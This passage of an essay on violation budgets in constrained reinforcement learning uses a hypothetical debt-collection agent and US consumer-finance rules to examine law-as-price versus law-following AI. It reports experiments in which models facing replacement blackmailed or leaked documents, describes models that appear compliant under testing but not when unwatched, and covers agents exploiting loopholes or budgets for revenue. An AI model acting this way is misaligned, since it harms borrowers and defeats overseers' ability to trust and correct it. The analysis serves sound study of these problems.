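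If every act carries some risk of a violation, no policy can meet a zero budget. The agent in the running example can always comply by not making prohibited calls, but Tate & Kirlin could not send letters without some risk. If each letter has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of reaching someone in bankruptcy, a batch of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such letter. A zero budget would forbid even a single letter. If another law requires the collector to make contact, as with the call about avoiding foreclosure, failing to make contact is also a violation, and the problem has no solution.

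If only violations that appear in the records carry a cost, the problem usually has a solution again. A policy with zero cost then exists as long as the agent always has at least one act available that its records don't mark as prohibited. Errors can still happen, and the lender has to answer for them under the defense.

### Why engineers choose small positive budgets

Engineers often avoid these difficulties by tolerating a small chance of violation. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) define total cost to be zero exactly when no state in a run breaks the safety rule, but they require a zero total only with a chosen probability. Because the agent learns from a limited number of trials, they also require a chosen level of confidence that the policy meets this requirement.

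Their test starts by treating every possible probability of a clean run, meaning one without a violation, as equally likely. After n clean runs, the confidence that the true probability is at least p is 1 − pⁿ⁺¹. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 298 clean runs for p = 0.99 and 2,994 for p = 0.999. A zero budget requires p = 1, for which the confidence stays at zero after any number of clean runs. The test therefore cannot certify a zero budget, and certainty would have to come from how the developer builds the agent.

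How much a small tolerance allows also depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one month's work on one account, a 99 percent requirement allows violations against 100 of the 10,000 borrowers each month. If a run is a month's work on all the accounts, the same requirement limits the risk to each borrower to about one in a million.

A small positive budget on expected cost gives the algorithms the slack they need and allows little expected harm. With a budget of 0.01, for example, the agent's best plan is to make one of the $400 calls with 1 percent probability each month, or about once every eight years. But that call would still be deliberate, and the lender would have no better defense for it than for ten such calls a month.

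## The price that a budget puts on a violation

Any positive budget lets an agent trade violations for money, at a price equal to what one more violation would gain. In the earlier example, a prohibited call gains $400 from each of five borrowers, $50 from each of 200 others and $5 from each of the rest. A budget of ten therefore sets the price at $50, whether or not anyone at the lender chose that figure.

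### From a budget to a price

The price comes from a method named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. The method doesn't forbid the agent to exceed the limit. It charges λ for each expected violation above d and gives a credit of λ for each one below. With R(π) and C(π) again standing for expected reward and expected cost, the agent's score, called the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

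In the running example, the agent makes a prohibited call to account i with probability xᵢ and gains gᵢ from it. Each call costs 1, so the score can be rearranged as

L = λd + Σ (gᵢ − λ)xᵢ.

For a fixed λ, the accounts no longer compete for a shared budget, and the agent can decide each one separately. It makes the call if gᵢ is above λ and doesn't if gᵢ is below λ. If the two are equal, either choice gives the same score. The best possible score is therefore

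D(λ) = λd + Σ max(gᵢ − λ, 0).

D(λ) is never lower than the best revenue within the budget, because a policy within the budget incurs no charge and may earn a credit. The right price makes D(λ) equal that revenue. At prices between $50 and $400, only five accounts are worth calling, so each dollar added to the price raises D by 10 − 5 = $5. At prices between $5 and $50, 205 accounts are worth calling, so each added dollar lowers D by $195. D is lowest at λ = $50, where it equals 50 × 10 + 5 × 350 = $2,250, the revenue from the ten best calls.

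The same calculation gives a price for every other positive budget.

| Expected prohibited calls allowed a month | Implied price of a call |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | $400 |
| Exactly 5 | Anything from $50 to $400 |
| Between 5 and 205 | $50 |
| Exactly 205 | Anything from $5 to $50 |
| Between 205 and 10,000 | $5 |
| More than 10,000 | $0 |

These prices depend on what the calls earn, not on the harm they do. A lender that cut its budget from 200 prohibited calls a month to 6 would spare borrowers 194 calls a month without changing the price.

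### Why the price can't replace the budget

Suppose a manager learns that the price is $50, drops the budget and tells the agent to maximize revenue minus $50 for each prohibited call. The five best calls still gain $350 each after the charge, but the next 200 gain nothing. If the agent makes n calls, with n between 5 and 205, its score is

2,000 + 50(n − 5) − 50n = $1,750,

whatever n is. The agent has no reason to prefer ten violations to 205. At a price of $51 it stops at five, and at $49 it makes all 205. No price leads it to choose ten, and an error of one dollar can change the monthly total by 200.

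In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls trying to fold a constraint into the reward the "scalarization fallacy". In his two-state example, the correct price is 1. Moving right earns 1 and loses 1 on the second score, so at that price it is worth the same as staying. If the agent starts on the left 80 percent of the time, every policy has a combined score of 0.4, including always moving, which breaks the limit, and always staying, which earns only half the reward possible within the limit.

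The argument applies well beyond this example. Following a budget may require choosing at random, which maximizing a single reward doesn't require. A program that receives the combined reward may therefore return a policy that is optimal for that reward but doesn't solve the constrained problem.

Multipliers are still useful if the algorithm keeps adjusting them while it changes the policy. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier has to adjust faster than the policy. When he did this in a small simulation, the policy oscillated somewhat, then settled on the required probability of one half. When he reversed the speeds, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He found the reversed version in nearly all the papers that used two speeds, although he hadn't seen a complete analysis of his own version. In the lender's case, a badly adjusted multiplier could lead to five prohibited calls in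 one month and 205 in the next.

### What a single reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a goal can be expressed this way, with a reward that depends only on the latest experience, exactly when the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. A limit on expected cost can violate two of them.

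The first is independence. If someone prefers plan A to plan B, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both should not reverse the preference. Suppose the agent makes five prohibited calls and earns $2,000 under plan A, and makes 20 and earns $2,750 under plan B. With a budget of ten, the lender must prefer A, because B is over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent follows its plan or makes no prohibited calls and earns nothing that month. Plan A has 2.5 expected violations and earns $1,000 on average, and plan B has ten and earns $1,375. Both are within the budget, so the lender now prefers B because it earns more.

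The second is continuity, which requires that some lottery between a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them. The lender prefers ten prohibited calls to none, since they bring in money, and none to eleven, since eleven is over the limit. A lottery between ten and eleven calls with any chance of eleven has an expected count above ten, so it is worse than making none. Ten calls for certain is better than making none, so no lottery between ten and eleven is exactly as good as making none.

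A strict duty conflicts only with continuity. Suppose the lender ranks plans by expected violations and uses revenue only to break ties. This ranking satisfies independence, since adding the same outcome to two plans never changes their order, but it breaks continuity because no amount of money compensates for any added risk of a violation. This is a reasonable way to formalize the idea that a duty has no price. A budget also conflicts with independence, because what the agent is allowed to do in one month depends on what it would have done in months that never happened.

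### The case for treating law as a price

On the law-as-price view, a legal duty is a choice between complying and paying the penalty. Its classic source is *The Path of the Law* (1897), in which Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about the material consequences he can predict. For Holmes, the common-law duty to keep a contract meant a prediction that whoever broke it would have to pay damages.

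Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave the idea an economic form. In the simplest version, a violation does harm h, and the authorities catch the violator with probability p. A fine of

f = h / p

makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If a prohibited call does $100 of harm and the authorities catch one in 20, the fine should be $2,000. A lender then makes the call only if it gains more than $100.

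If the fine equals the harm that a violation does, the lender doesn't need a budget, because the number of violations follows from the harm. Its agent makes the five calls worth $400 each and none of those worth $50. Budgets of ten and zero both do worse by this standard. A budget of ten permits five calls that each do $100 of harm for a gain of $50, and a budget of zero rules out calls whose gains exceed their harm.

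Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel applied this reasoning to company managers in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982). They argued that penalties measure how much Congress wants firms to sacrifice to follow a rule, and that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules" when doing so is profitable. They limited this claim to economic regulation and excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. Within those limits the argument has some force, since a firm that treated every technical rule as absolute would spend far more to remove some risks than anyone could gain from their removal.

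Debt collection fits the argument badly because Becker's comparison works only if the violator's gain is a gain for society. When a frightened borrower pays $400, most of the lender's gain is the borrower's loss. Better collection may make credit cheaper for other people, but that benefit could be much smaller than the amount collected.

The formula also assumes that the violator can't choose its chance of getting caught. Suppose the $2,000 fine reflects an average chance of one in 20, but the agent learns that some borrowers complain successfully only one time in 200. The expected fine for calling them is $10 instead of $100, so a call that earns $50 becomes profitable.

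### Prices, sanctions and rules that people accept

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes prices from sanctions, which the economic view tends to merge. A price is money a person must pay to do something permitted, while a sanction is a detriment the law imposes for doing something forbidden. For example, a parking meter fee is a price, and a fine for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction.

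Under a price, a person's cost rises smoothly as they do more of an activity, so a small change in the price changes how much of it they do. A sanction makes the cost jump at the legal line. If the jump is large enough, people stay within the law, and a moderate change in the penalty has little effect on their behavior.

Officials also need to know how much harm an activity does before they can set a price on it, whereas to impose a sanction they need to know which conduct to prohibit. Congress can decide that collectors shouldn't call people at inconvenient hours without first working out how much such a call harms each borrower. The higher penalties for knowing violations also look more like sanctions, since a nine o'clock call disturbs the borrower just as much if the collector made it by mistake. Becker's formula can explain some of the difference, since it would justify a larger fine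 if deliberate violators are better at hiding, but it doesn't explain why the conduct is still a violation after the collector has paid.

H. L. A. Hart raised a deeper objection in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone who watches traffic without accepting its rules may treat a red light as a sign that drivers will probably stop. Drivers who accept the rule treat the light as a reason to stop and criticize people who don't. Hart called this the internal point of view. Drivers who take it use the rule as a standard for their own and other people's conduct, but they don't have to think it is morally good. The bad man's perspective leaves these people out, although a legal system depends on them, especially among officials such as judges, who aren't trying to predict their own punishment when they ask what the law requires.

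In the lender's formula, a price adds a number to the comparison between calling and waiting, whereas a rule that the agent accepts in Hart's sense would settle the choice before the agent compared the two.

### Directors who choose profitable violations

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rejects Easterbrook and Fischel's advice. In *Metro Communication Corp. BVI v. Advanced Mobilecomm Technologies Inc.* (2004), its Court of Chancery considered allegations of bribery at a telecommunications venture in Brazil. The court wrote that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty of loyalty to the business, may not choose to run it illegally even if they believe that doing so will be profitable.

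The same court went further in *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011). An explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine had killed 29 miners the year before, and shareholders accused the directors of tolerating a business strategy that put profit ahead of safety law. Leo Strine, who had also decided the *Metro* case, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A director who knowingly has a company seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it, however much the company earns. Strine nevertheless refused to block the merger the shareholders were challenging.

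A board that approved ten prohibited calls a month to earn $2,250 would have trouble distinguishing itself from the directors these opinions describe. It would be in a much better position if it had expected ten errors despite careful procedures, because it would not have chosen to profit from them.

Directors owe these duties to the company, so shareholders can enforce them but borrowers can't. Shareholders also benefit from profitable violations until someone discovers them, so they have little reason to sue early. The cases are strong evidence of what the law requires of directors, but much weaker evidence of what directors will do.

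### Designing an agent to obey

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues extend the dispute to software in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which compares two kinds of AI agent that are loyal to their principal, the person or firm they work for. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever it expects the benefit to its principal to exceed the cost. It may still obey many laws, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

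An agent with a violation budget falls between the two. It stops at ten calls even if an eleventh would be profitable, whereas a henchman would continue. Within the budget, it chooses violations much as a henchman would.

The case for building the second kind draws on how the law treats other agents. An employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. Delaware grants charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and directors must monitor for violations by others. O'Keefe and colleagues add that software lacks the fear of personal liability that human subordinates have. A henchman's main reason to obey the law is to keep its principal out of trouble. But engineers design an agent's dispositions, so they don't have to give it those of the bad man.

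Despite its name, *Law-Following AI* doesn't ask agents to obey every law perfectly, and it would sometimes let them take actions that may turn out to be illegal. Its case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and it leaves open when to require law-following agents elsewhere. A lender could therefore accept the proposal and still allow some calls whose legality is uncertain. The nine o'clock call isn't one of these, because the agent's own records mark it as prohibited.

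Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, likewise treat legal compliance as a minimum that other safeguards should build on. They list probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees as possible levels of assurance, so their framework allows both a small positive risk and a strict prohibition. They also warn that rigid obedience can be unjust, citing the necessity defense and civil disobedience, but those examples concern people who break the law in an emergency or to oppose an injustice and don't support a lender that breaks it for revenue.

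There are also practical reasons for caution. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) points out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and suggests that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. This concern is weaker for debt collection, because the collector's obedience benefits the borrower.

Liability can improve an insured firm's conduct only if the insurer prices the risk accurately or helps to reduce it. Some workshop participants doubted that insurers could do either for AI. They pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance seems not to have led firms to adopt better practices. If the lender's premium is the same for five prohibited calls as for 205, the penalty has little effect on its choice between them.

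Even a law-following agent may need Holmes's method to find out what the law is. Lawfare suggests that it could judge whether an act is legal by predicting what a court would decide. A henchman would multiply the probability of losing in court by the penalty and compare the result with the profit. A law-following agent would use the prediction to decide whether the act was too likely to be illegal, regardless of the profit.

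### Can obedience be built in?

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal argument but objects that nobody has shown how to make obedience last. A model may learn to look lawful during tests but behave differently once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic put 16 leading models into simulated companies and either threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with their simulated company's. Every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmail or leaking confidential documents. Direct instructions not to do so reduced the behavior but didn't end it.

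The scenarios were artificial, and the paper also reports better results. In a test with 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, most of the eight models refused more than 90 percent. But those requests were openly unlawful, and a collections agent is more likely to face a profitable call that looks ordinary until the agent checks the borrower's file.

Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that optimizes for the letter may find the nearest act that the wording doesn't cover, as when a collector whose calls are limited sends unlimited texts instead. Following the spirit requires judgments about a law's purpose, and people disagree over such judgments, which was a reason to prefer law to moral values.

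The objection to built-in obedience is serious, but it isn't a reason to prefer penalties. A penalty in training also has to shape what the model does later, and a model can avoid it by hiding its violations. The objection is also weaker for duties that a separate program can check, as New York's rules engine checked levies. To comply with the general ban on harassment, the lender depends much more on the agent's judgment and on the monitoring after release that Hernandez Delgado recommends.

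### Late parents and delivery trucks

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested how people respond to a price on misconduct in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after closing time and a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks of observation, six centers began charging 10 shekels for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels.

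Lateness roughly doubled at the six centers, with no such rise at the others. It stayed high after the six centers dropped the fine about three months later. The increase is evidence against a simple deterrence model, which predicts that even a small fine will reduce lateness a little. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to come on time and began to see the teacher's extra time as something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, that parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them for being late.

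The study doesn't show that large fines fail. Its subjects were also parents who already felt some obligation, which a penalty could weaken. An agent that learns about prohibited calls only through a charge of $50 starts without the obligation that the parents lost.

New York City's stipulated fine program supports the price view better. Delivery companies in the program give up the right to contest parking tickets and pay a preset, usually reduced amount for each type of ticket. The city avoids hearings, and the companies can predict their costs. Matthew Haag and Winnie Hu reported in The New York Times in 2019 that FedEx, FreshDirect, Peapod and UPS had received about 515,000 parking summonses in 2018, with $27 million in fines. In 2013 the same companies had received about 372,000 and paid $21.8 million. The number of summonses rose by 38 percent, while the average amount per summons fell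 from about $59 to $52.

The figures show that large companies can keep operating under a steady stream of fines, but not that the discounts caused more illegal parking, because online shopping grew quickly over those years. This may be tolerable for parking, because a truck in a traffic lane imposes small delays on many people, the city wants the deliveries, and there may be no legal space nearby. If the city is content with the result, it could sell the curb space openly and call the payment a price. But a borrower who has asked a lender not to call before noon has a personal claim to be left alone, and the lender doesn't get her consent by paying the government.

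### A price that falls with scale

The damages provision of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act makes it especially hard to assign a price to each violation. Courts have generally applied its $1,000 limit on additional damages per lawsuit, not per violation, so a second prohibited call to the same borrower may not raise that limit.

In a class action, each named plaintiff can still recover up to $1,000 in additional damages. However many other borrowers are in the class, their additional damages together can't exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less.

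| Borrowers in the class | Maximum per borrower, collector worth $50 million or more | Maximum per borrower, collector worth $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $20 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $2 |

For the lender's 10,000 accounts, the first column gives $50 each, which happens to equal the price implied by a budget of ten. But $50 is an average, and once the damages reach the cap, another violation doesn't increase them.

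Suppose the lender is worth at least $50 million and its agent makes one prohibited call a month to each borrower it selects, with the same gains as before. Borrowers have a year to sue. The next table compares a year's revenue with the maximum additional damages. It assumes that every borrower in the first two rows sues alone and wins the full $1,000, and that the borrowers in the last row win a single class action. It leaves out the separate awards to named plaintiffs.

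| Borrowers called each month | Revenue in a year | Maximum additional damages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $24,000 | $5,000 | +$19,000 |
| 205 | $144,000 | $205,000 | −$61,000 |
| 10,000 | $731,700 | $500,000 | +$231,700 |

Violating everyone's rights is the most profitable of these three plans, even under the table's assumption that the lender is certain to lose in court. Any chance of escaping a lawsuit makes the plan even more attractive.

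A real lender would face other costs, including actual damages, the borrowers' legal fees, liability under state law and regulators' penalties. Borrowers can also leave the class and sue alone. These costs might well make the plan unprofitable, but the total would depend on how many people sue and how active regulators are that year.

The cap makes sense as protection for collectors, since a technical mistake in a form letter could otherwise bankrupt a small firm. But it is a poor measure of how much Congress wants a collector to sacrifice. If it measured that, Congress would have cared about the first few hundred borrowers in a class and not at all about the ten-thousandth, even though the Act gives them all the same right.

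## Duties that the law itself measures as rates or totals

The damages cap limits what a collector pays for violations, but the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act sets no number of violations that a collector may commit. Some related laws do set such a number. They are the best evidence that a legal duty can work as a budget, so it matters what each one counts, over what period and for whom, and what happens to a company that exceeds the limit.

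### Abandoned sales calls

Telemarketers often use predictive dialers, which call several numbers for each free salesperson because many people won't answer. When too many people answer at once, some hear silence or a click. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) Telemarketing Sales Rule, such a call is abandoned if no salesperson is on the line within two seconds of the person's greeting. The FTC has said that the rule doesn't cover reminders about overdue payments, so a lender's agent would have to follow it when selling loans but not when collecting on them.

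The telemarketing rule bans abandoning any call. But under eCFR's *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, the rule's current text, a telemarketer isn't liable if it abandons no more than 3 percent of the calls that people answer and meets a few other conditions. It must calculate the rate separately for each campaign, over the whole campaign if that lasts less than 30 days and otherwise over each successive 30-day period. The text doesn't require the abandoned calls to be accidental, so a telemarketer may set its dialer to use the full 3 percent, much as an agent uses up a violation budget.

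Suppose people answer 10,000 of a telemarketer's calls in one period. If the telemarketer abandons 300 of them, it isn't liable for any, but if it abandons 301, it loses its protection and the ban applies to all 301. The penalty per call can still be tiny. In one 2008 case, a company that had abandoned more than 46 million calls had to pay only $180,000 of a $3 million penalty, or less than half a cent per call, because it couldn't afford more.

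A rate also differs from a total in a way that affects the formula. Let aᵢ be 1 if the telemarketer abandons answered call i and 0 if it doesn't. With N answered calls, the limit is

Σ aᵢ ≤ 0.03N, or equivalently Σ (aᵢ − 0.03) ≤ 0.

Each abandoned call adds 0.97 to the second sum and each connected call subtracts 0.03, so the law lets 33 connected calls offset one abandoned call. One company complained to the FTC that telemarketers might prolong a campaign they would otherwise have ended, just to lower its abandonment rate.

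### Why the FTC lengthened the period

Until October 2008, a telemarketer had to keep abandoned calls within 3 percent in each campaign every day. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) changed this. It explains that dialers rely on statistical predictions, which are less accurate for short lists, so one bad hour late in the day could put a small campaign over the limit. Industry groups said that community newspapers with fewer than 5,000 names to call suffered most, and that companies might go back to dialing by hand or set their dialers well below 3 percent.

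That safety margin can be estimated by assuming that one abandoned call doesn't make another more likely. If people answer 200 calls a day, the daily limit is six abandoned calls. To keep the risk of exceeding it to 5 percent on any day, the telemarketer has to aim for an average abandonment rate of about 1.7 percent. Over 30 days the limit is 180 out of 6,000, and the telemarketer can aim for about 2.7 percent with the same risk per period. The expected number of abandoned calls rises from about 100 a month to about 160. A campaign with 20,000 answered calls a day could already aim for 2.8 percent under the daily limit, so it gains almost nothing from the longer period.

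When the FTC (2008) announced the change, it expected no "appreciable increase" in abandoned calls. In its longer explanation, it conceded that there might be a modest increase, since telemarketers would no longer have to leave room for sudden spikes. The increase may be modest for the industry as a whole, but it could be large in the small campaigns that the FTC wanted to help.

Nearly all the consumers who commented on the change opposed it, and several consumer groups said the only acceptable rate of abandoned calls was zero. The National Consumers League pointed out that airlines may overbook but must compensate the passengers they bump, whereas nobody compensates people who answer abandoned calls. AARP, which represents older Americans, said silent calls worry people, especially women living alone. The FTC replied that it had already weighed these harms against the savings from predictive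 dialers and had reduced the harms by requiring callers to identify themselves.

### Who gets the abandoned calls

Many companies also wanted to calculate one rate for all their campaigns, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then allowed. The FTC refused because it feared that telemarketers would direct a disproportionate share of abandoned calls to the people they valued least. Telemarketers had more reason to keep abandonment rates low in wealthy zip codes than in poorer ones.

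A trade group objected that a low rate in a small campaign could never offset a high rate in a large one. The FTC answered that a low rate in a large campaign can offset a high rate in a small one. For example, if a company abandons 20 percent of 1,000 answered calls in one campaign and 1 percent of 9,000 in another, its combined rate is only 2.9 percent.

The FTC had no data showing that telemarketers did this, and companies denied having any reason to. It relied instead on their financial incentive to do it. An agent trained to maximize revenue would respond to the same incentive. The FCC later adopted the FTC's method. Its current rule, which *TCPA Tools Necessary for Compliance* quotes, applies the 3 percent limit to "a single calling campaign".

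Separate campaigns only partly solve the problem, because the FTC treats all offers of the same product for the same seller as one campaign, even if the terms or the script change. A dialer that could predict who would spend the least could still direct the abandoned calls to those people within a campaign.

The FCC limits certain commercial calls that contain no advertising. Under the text in the eCFR, a caller may make no more than three of them to a home line in any 30 consecutive days. As with Regulation F's seven-call count, a caller can't make up for too many calls to one household by making fewer to another.

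### Duties on every call

The 3 percent allowance applies only to abandoned calls. To keep its protection, a telemarketer must also let every unanswered call ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings. Whenever no salesperson is free in time, the telemarketer must promptly play a recording that gives the seller's name and telephone number. These conditions have no percentage allowance, so the telemarketer must identify the seller even on abandoned calls that fall within the 3 percent.

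Other duties in the same section of the rule also apply call by call. Without consent, a telemarketer may not call a home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., and the text makes no exception for a small number of calls outside those hours. A telemarketer also may not call people who have asked it to stop. It has a defense to that violation, similar to the bona fide error defense, which applies only if it had written procedures, trained its staff, monitored compliance and made the call because of an error. The defense doesn't depend on how many errors the telemarketer made.

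The FTC thus set a rate for a side effect of dialing machines but set none for calls at forbidden hours, which a telemarketer can avoid by checking the clock. The prohibited calls in the running example are of the second kind.

### Mortgage fees that may rise together

A US mortgage lender must send applicants a Loan Estimate, which lists the expected closing costs. Federal rules at 12 CFR 1026.19(e)(3) limit how far the actual charges can exceed the estimate. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.19*, explains which limit applies to which fees.

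| Fees | Permitted increase |
|---|---|
| Fees paid to the lender, a mortgage broker or an affiliate of either; outside services the borrower couldn't shop for; transfer taxes | None |
| Recording fees; required outside services the borrower could shop for, unless the borrower chose a provider who wasn't on the lender's list | 10 percent of the group's total |
| Prepaid interest, property insurance, property taxes and escrow deposits; required services from a provider who wasn't on the list; services the lender didn't require | No fixed limit, but the estimate must use the best information reasonably available |

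Suppose the estimated fees in the middle row add up to $1,000, including $300 for a settlement agent. The lender complies if the final total is no more than $1,100, whichever fees go up. The settlement agent could charge $400 if the other fees stayed the same. The lender could even include a $10 notary fee that it left off the estimate, as long as the total stayed within the limit. But if the $1,000 included $100 for a pest inspection that never took place, the lender must subtract that $100 from the estimate before comparing the totals, which lowers the limit to $990. The lender therefore can't raise the limit by listing services that nobody will perform.

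The rule treats all dollars of fees within this group as interchangeable, just as a budget treats violations. That is harmless here because the same borrower pays all the fees, so a higher charge for one service and a lower charge for another cancel out for that person. The rule never adds fees across borrowers, so a low total on one loan can't make up for an excess on another.

The lender's own fees can't offset each other, even within one loan. If it estimated $500 for processing and charges $501, it has broken the rule, even if another of its fees was $50 below its estimate. The commentary treats credits similarly. In one example, a lender promises a $750 credit to cover an appraisal, the appraisal costs $50 less than expected, and the lender reduces the credit by $50. The borrower's net cost hasn't changed, but the lender has broken the rule because it gave a smaller credit than it promised.

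A lender can cure these breaches with a refund. *TILA/RESPA Integrated Disclosures*, from the credit union trade group NAFCU, quotes the provision, under which a lender complies if it refunds the excess within 60 days of closing and sends corrected disclosures. A $1 refund corrects the $501 fee. If the middle group totals $1,130, the lender owes $30, because only the part above $1,100 is excess.

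The refund provision has the same weakness that Neufeld and colleagues found in specifications that accept a breach followed by a repair. A lender could deliberately overcharge everyone and return the money on the sixtieth day, which would amount to an interest-free loan from its customers. The provision alone doesn't rule this out, although the general ban on unfair practices might. A lender's agent would need a separate instruction to charge the right fee in the first place.

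The limits also depend largely on who sets a fee and who keeps it. A lender has no leeway on its own charges, because it chooses them and profits when they rise. It has some leeway on a county's recording fee, which it neither sets nor keeps. Transfer taxes are an exception, because they go to the government but no increase is allowed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues RFI on TRID Rule, Rescission and Reverse Mortgages* (2026) attributes this to a housing official who thought lenders always knew the tax in advance, though it presents this only as the blog's understanding. The blog post also urges the CFPB to loosen the limit.

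### The 2026 review

These limits are now under review. An executive order of March 2026 directed the CFPB to consider easing mortgage disclosure rules. In July, the CFPB asked in its *Request for Information Regarding Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* whether different tolerances would improve access to credit and lower borrowers' costs. It had proposed no rule change when comments closed on August 10, according to Cueto (2026), *Debate around CFPB's proposed mortgage disclosure rule changes rumbles on*. In the same article, Richard Horn, who led the original rulemaking, said the questions showed that the CFPB was willing to amend the tolerances.

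Consumer Finance Monitor argues that the CFPB never had the authority to set fixed limits, because the statutes require only good-faith estimates. If a court agreed, the fixed limits would revert to a good-faith standard. Instead of checking a total against $1,100, an agent would have to predict whether a judge would find that the estimate was made in good faith even though the total reached $1,120.

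### Margins for interest rates and data

The annual percentage rate (APR) expresses the cost of a loan, including certain fees, as a yearly rate. For most loans, the disclosed APR counts as accurate if it is within one-eighth of a percentage point of the true figure. The margin is one-quarter of a point for loans with irregular payments or several advances.

The CFPB's commentary on reverse mortgages gives an example with a disclosed APR of 7.00 percent. The lender need not do anything if the APR at closing is 7.10 percent, but must correct the disclosure if it is 7.15 percent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the borrower must receive the correction at least three business days before closing. Ordinary mortgages have a similar waiting period.

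This tolerance limits the size of each error, regardless of how often errors occur. Suppose one lender misstates the APR by 0.10 percentage points on each of 1,000 loans. All its disclosures count as accurate. Another lender gets 999 loans exactly right but is off by 0.15 points on the last, so it must correct that one. A budget on average error would favor the second lender, whose average error is 0.00015 points, compared with 0.10 for the first. To match the law, the cost function would have to assign 0 to any error within the tolerance and 1 to any error outside it, and every loan with a cost of 1 would need a correction.

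Tolerances for errors in mortgage data depend on how frequent the errors are. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report details of their loan applications, which regulators use partly to look for discrimination. Federal examiners check a sample of each lender's records. Under guidelines from 2017, the sample is 79 records for a lender with 501 to 100,000 records. If the examiners find four or more errors in any one data field, such as income, the lender must correct that field throughout its records and resubmit them, however accurate the other fields are.

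Because the test uses a sample, its result depends partly on luck. If 2 percent of a lender's income entries are wrong, the sample has about a 7 percent chance of containing four or more errors. If 5 percent are wrong, the chance is about 56 percent.

### Group statistics and individual applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, sex or age. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse on one of those grounds. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group when the lender lacks a good enough business reason or a less harmful policy would serve it as well. Detecting disparate impact requires comparing groups, whereas disparate treatment can happen to a single applicant.

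Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants. The second approval rate is 80 percent of the first. Lenders often use that ratio, which comes from employment guidelines, as a rough warning level. A policy that produces a ratio of 85 percent can still be unlawful if the lender can't justify it, so the 80 percent level isn't an allowance.

The lender could reject a qualified Black applicant because of her race and approve another Black applicant whom it would otherwise have turned down. The ratio would stay the same, but the lender would have discriminated against the first applicant. An agent whose only constraint was to keep the ratio above 80 percent might do this. It might also apply different credit standards to different races to reach the target, which would itself be disparate treatment.

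Even the law of disparate impact restricts this kind of offsetting. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates failed a promotion test much more often than white candidates. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that the final result was fair. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defense because the statute protects individuals, and promoting some Black candidates didn't compensate the others whom the test had excluded.

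The legal status of disparate impact in lending is disputed. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long recognized disparate impact claims under the name "effects test". In November 2025 the CFPB proposed amending the regulation to state that the Act doesn't support these claims. Inside Mortgage Finance reported in December that consumer advocates objected to the changes, saying they would make credit even harder to get in underserved markets.

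Other laws also apply. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and Massachusetts relied on state law in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. This dispute doesn't involve the ban on disparate treatment.

### Water permits with two limits

For factories that discharge wastewater continuously, US federal rules generally require permits to set both a monthly average limit and a daily maximum for each pollutant. If a permit sets these at 20 and 40 milligrams per liter, a factory that discharges 10 milligrams per liter on 29 days and 300 on the thirtieth meets the monthly limit, with an average of about 19.7, but far exceeds the daily maximum. A factory that discharges 30 milligrams per liter every day meets the daily maximum but exceeds the monthly limit.

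The two limits address different harms. Some pollutants build up over time, so their total matters, but a single surge can kill fish even in an otherwise clean month. Exceeding the monthly average can also have severe consequences, since some federal courts have counted a breach as a violation on every day of that month.

A lender that copied this design would have to apply the second limit to each borrower instead of each day, because a daily limit only prevents sudden bursts.

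### Actual totals and expected totals

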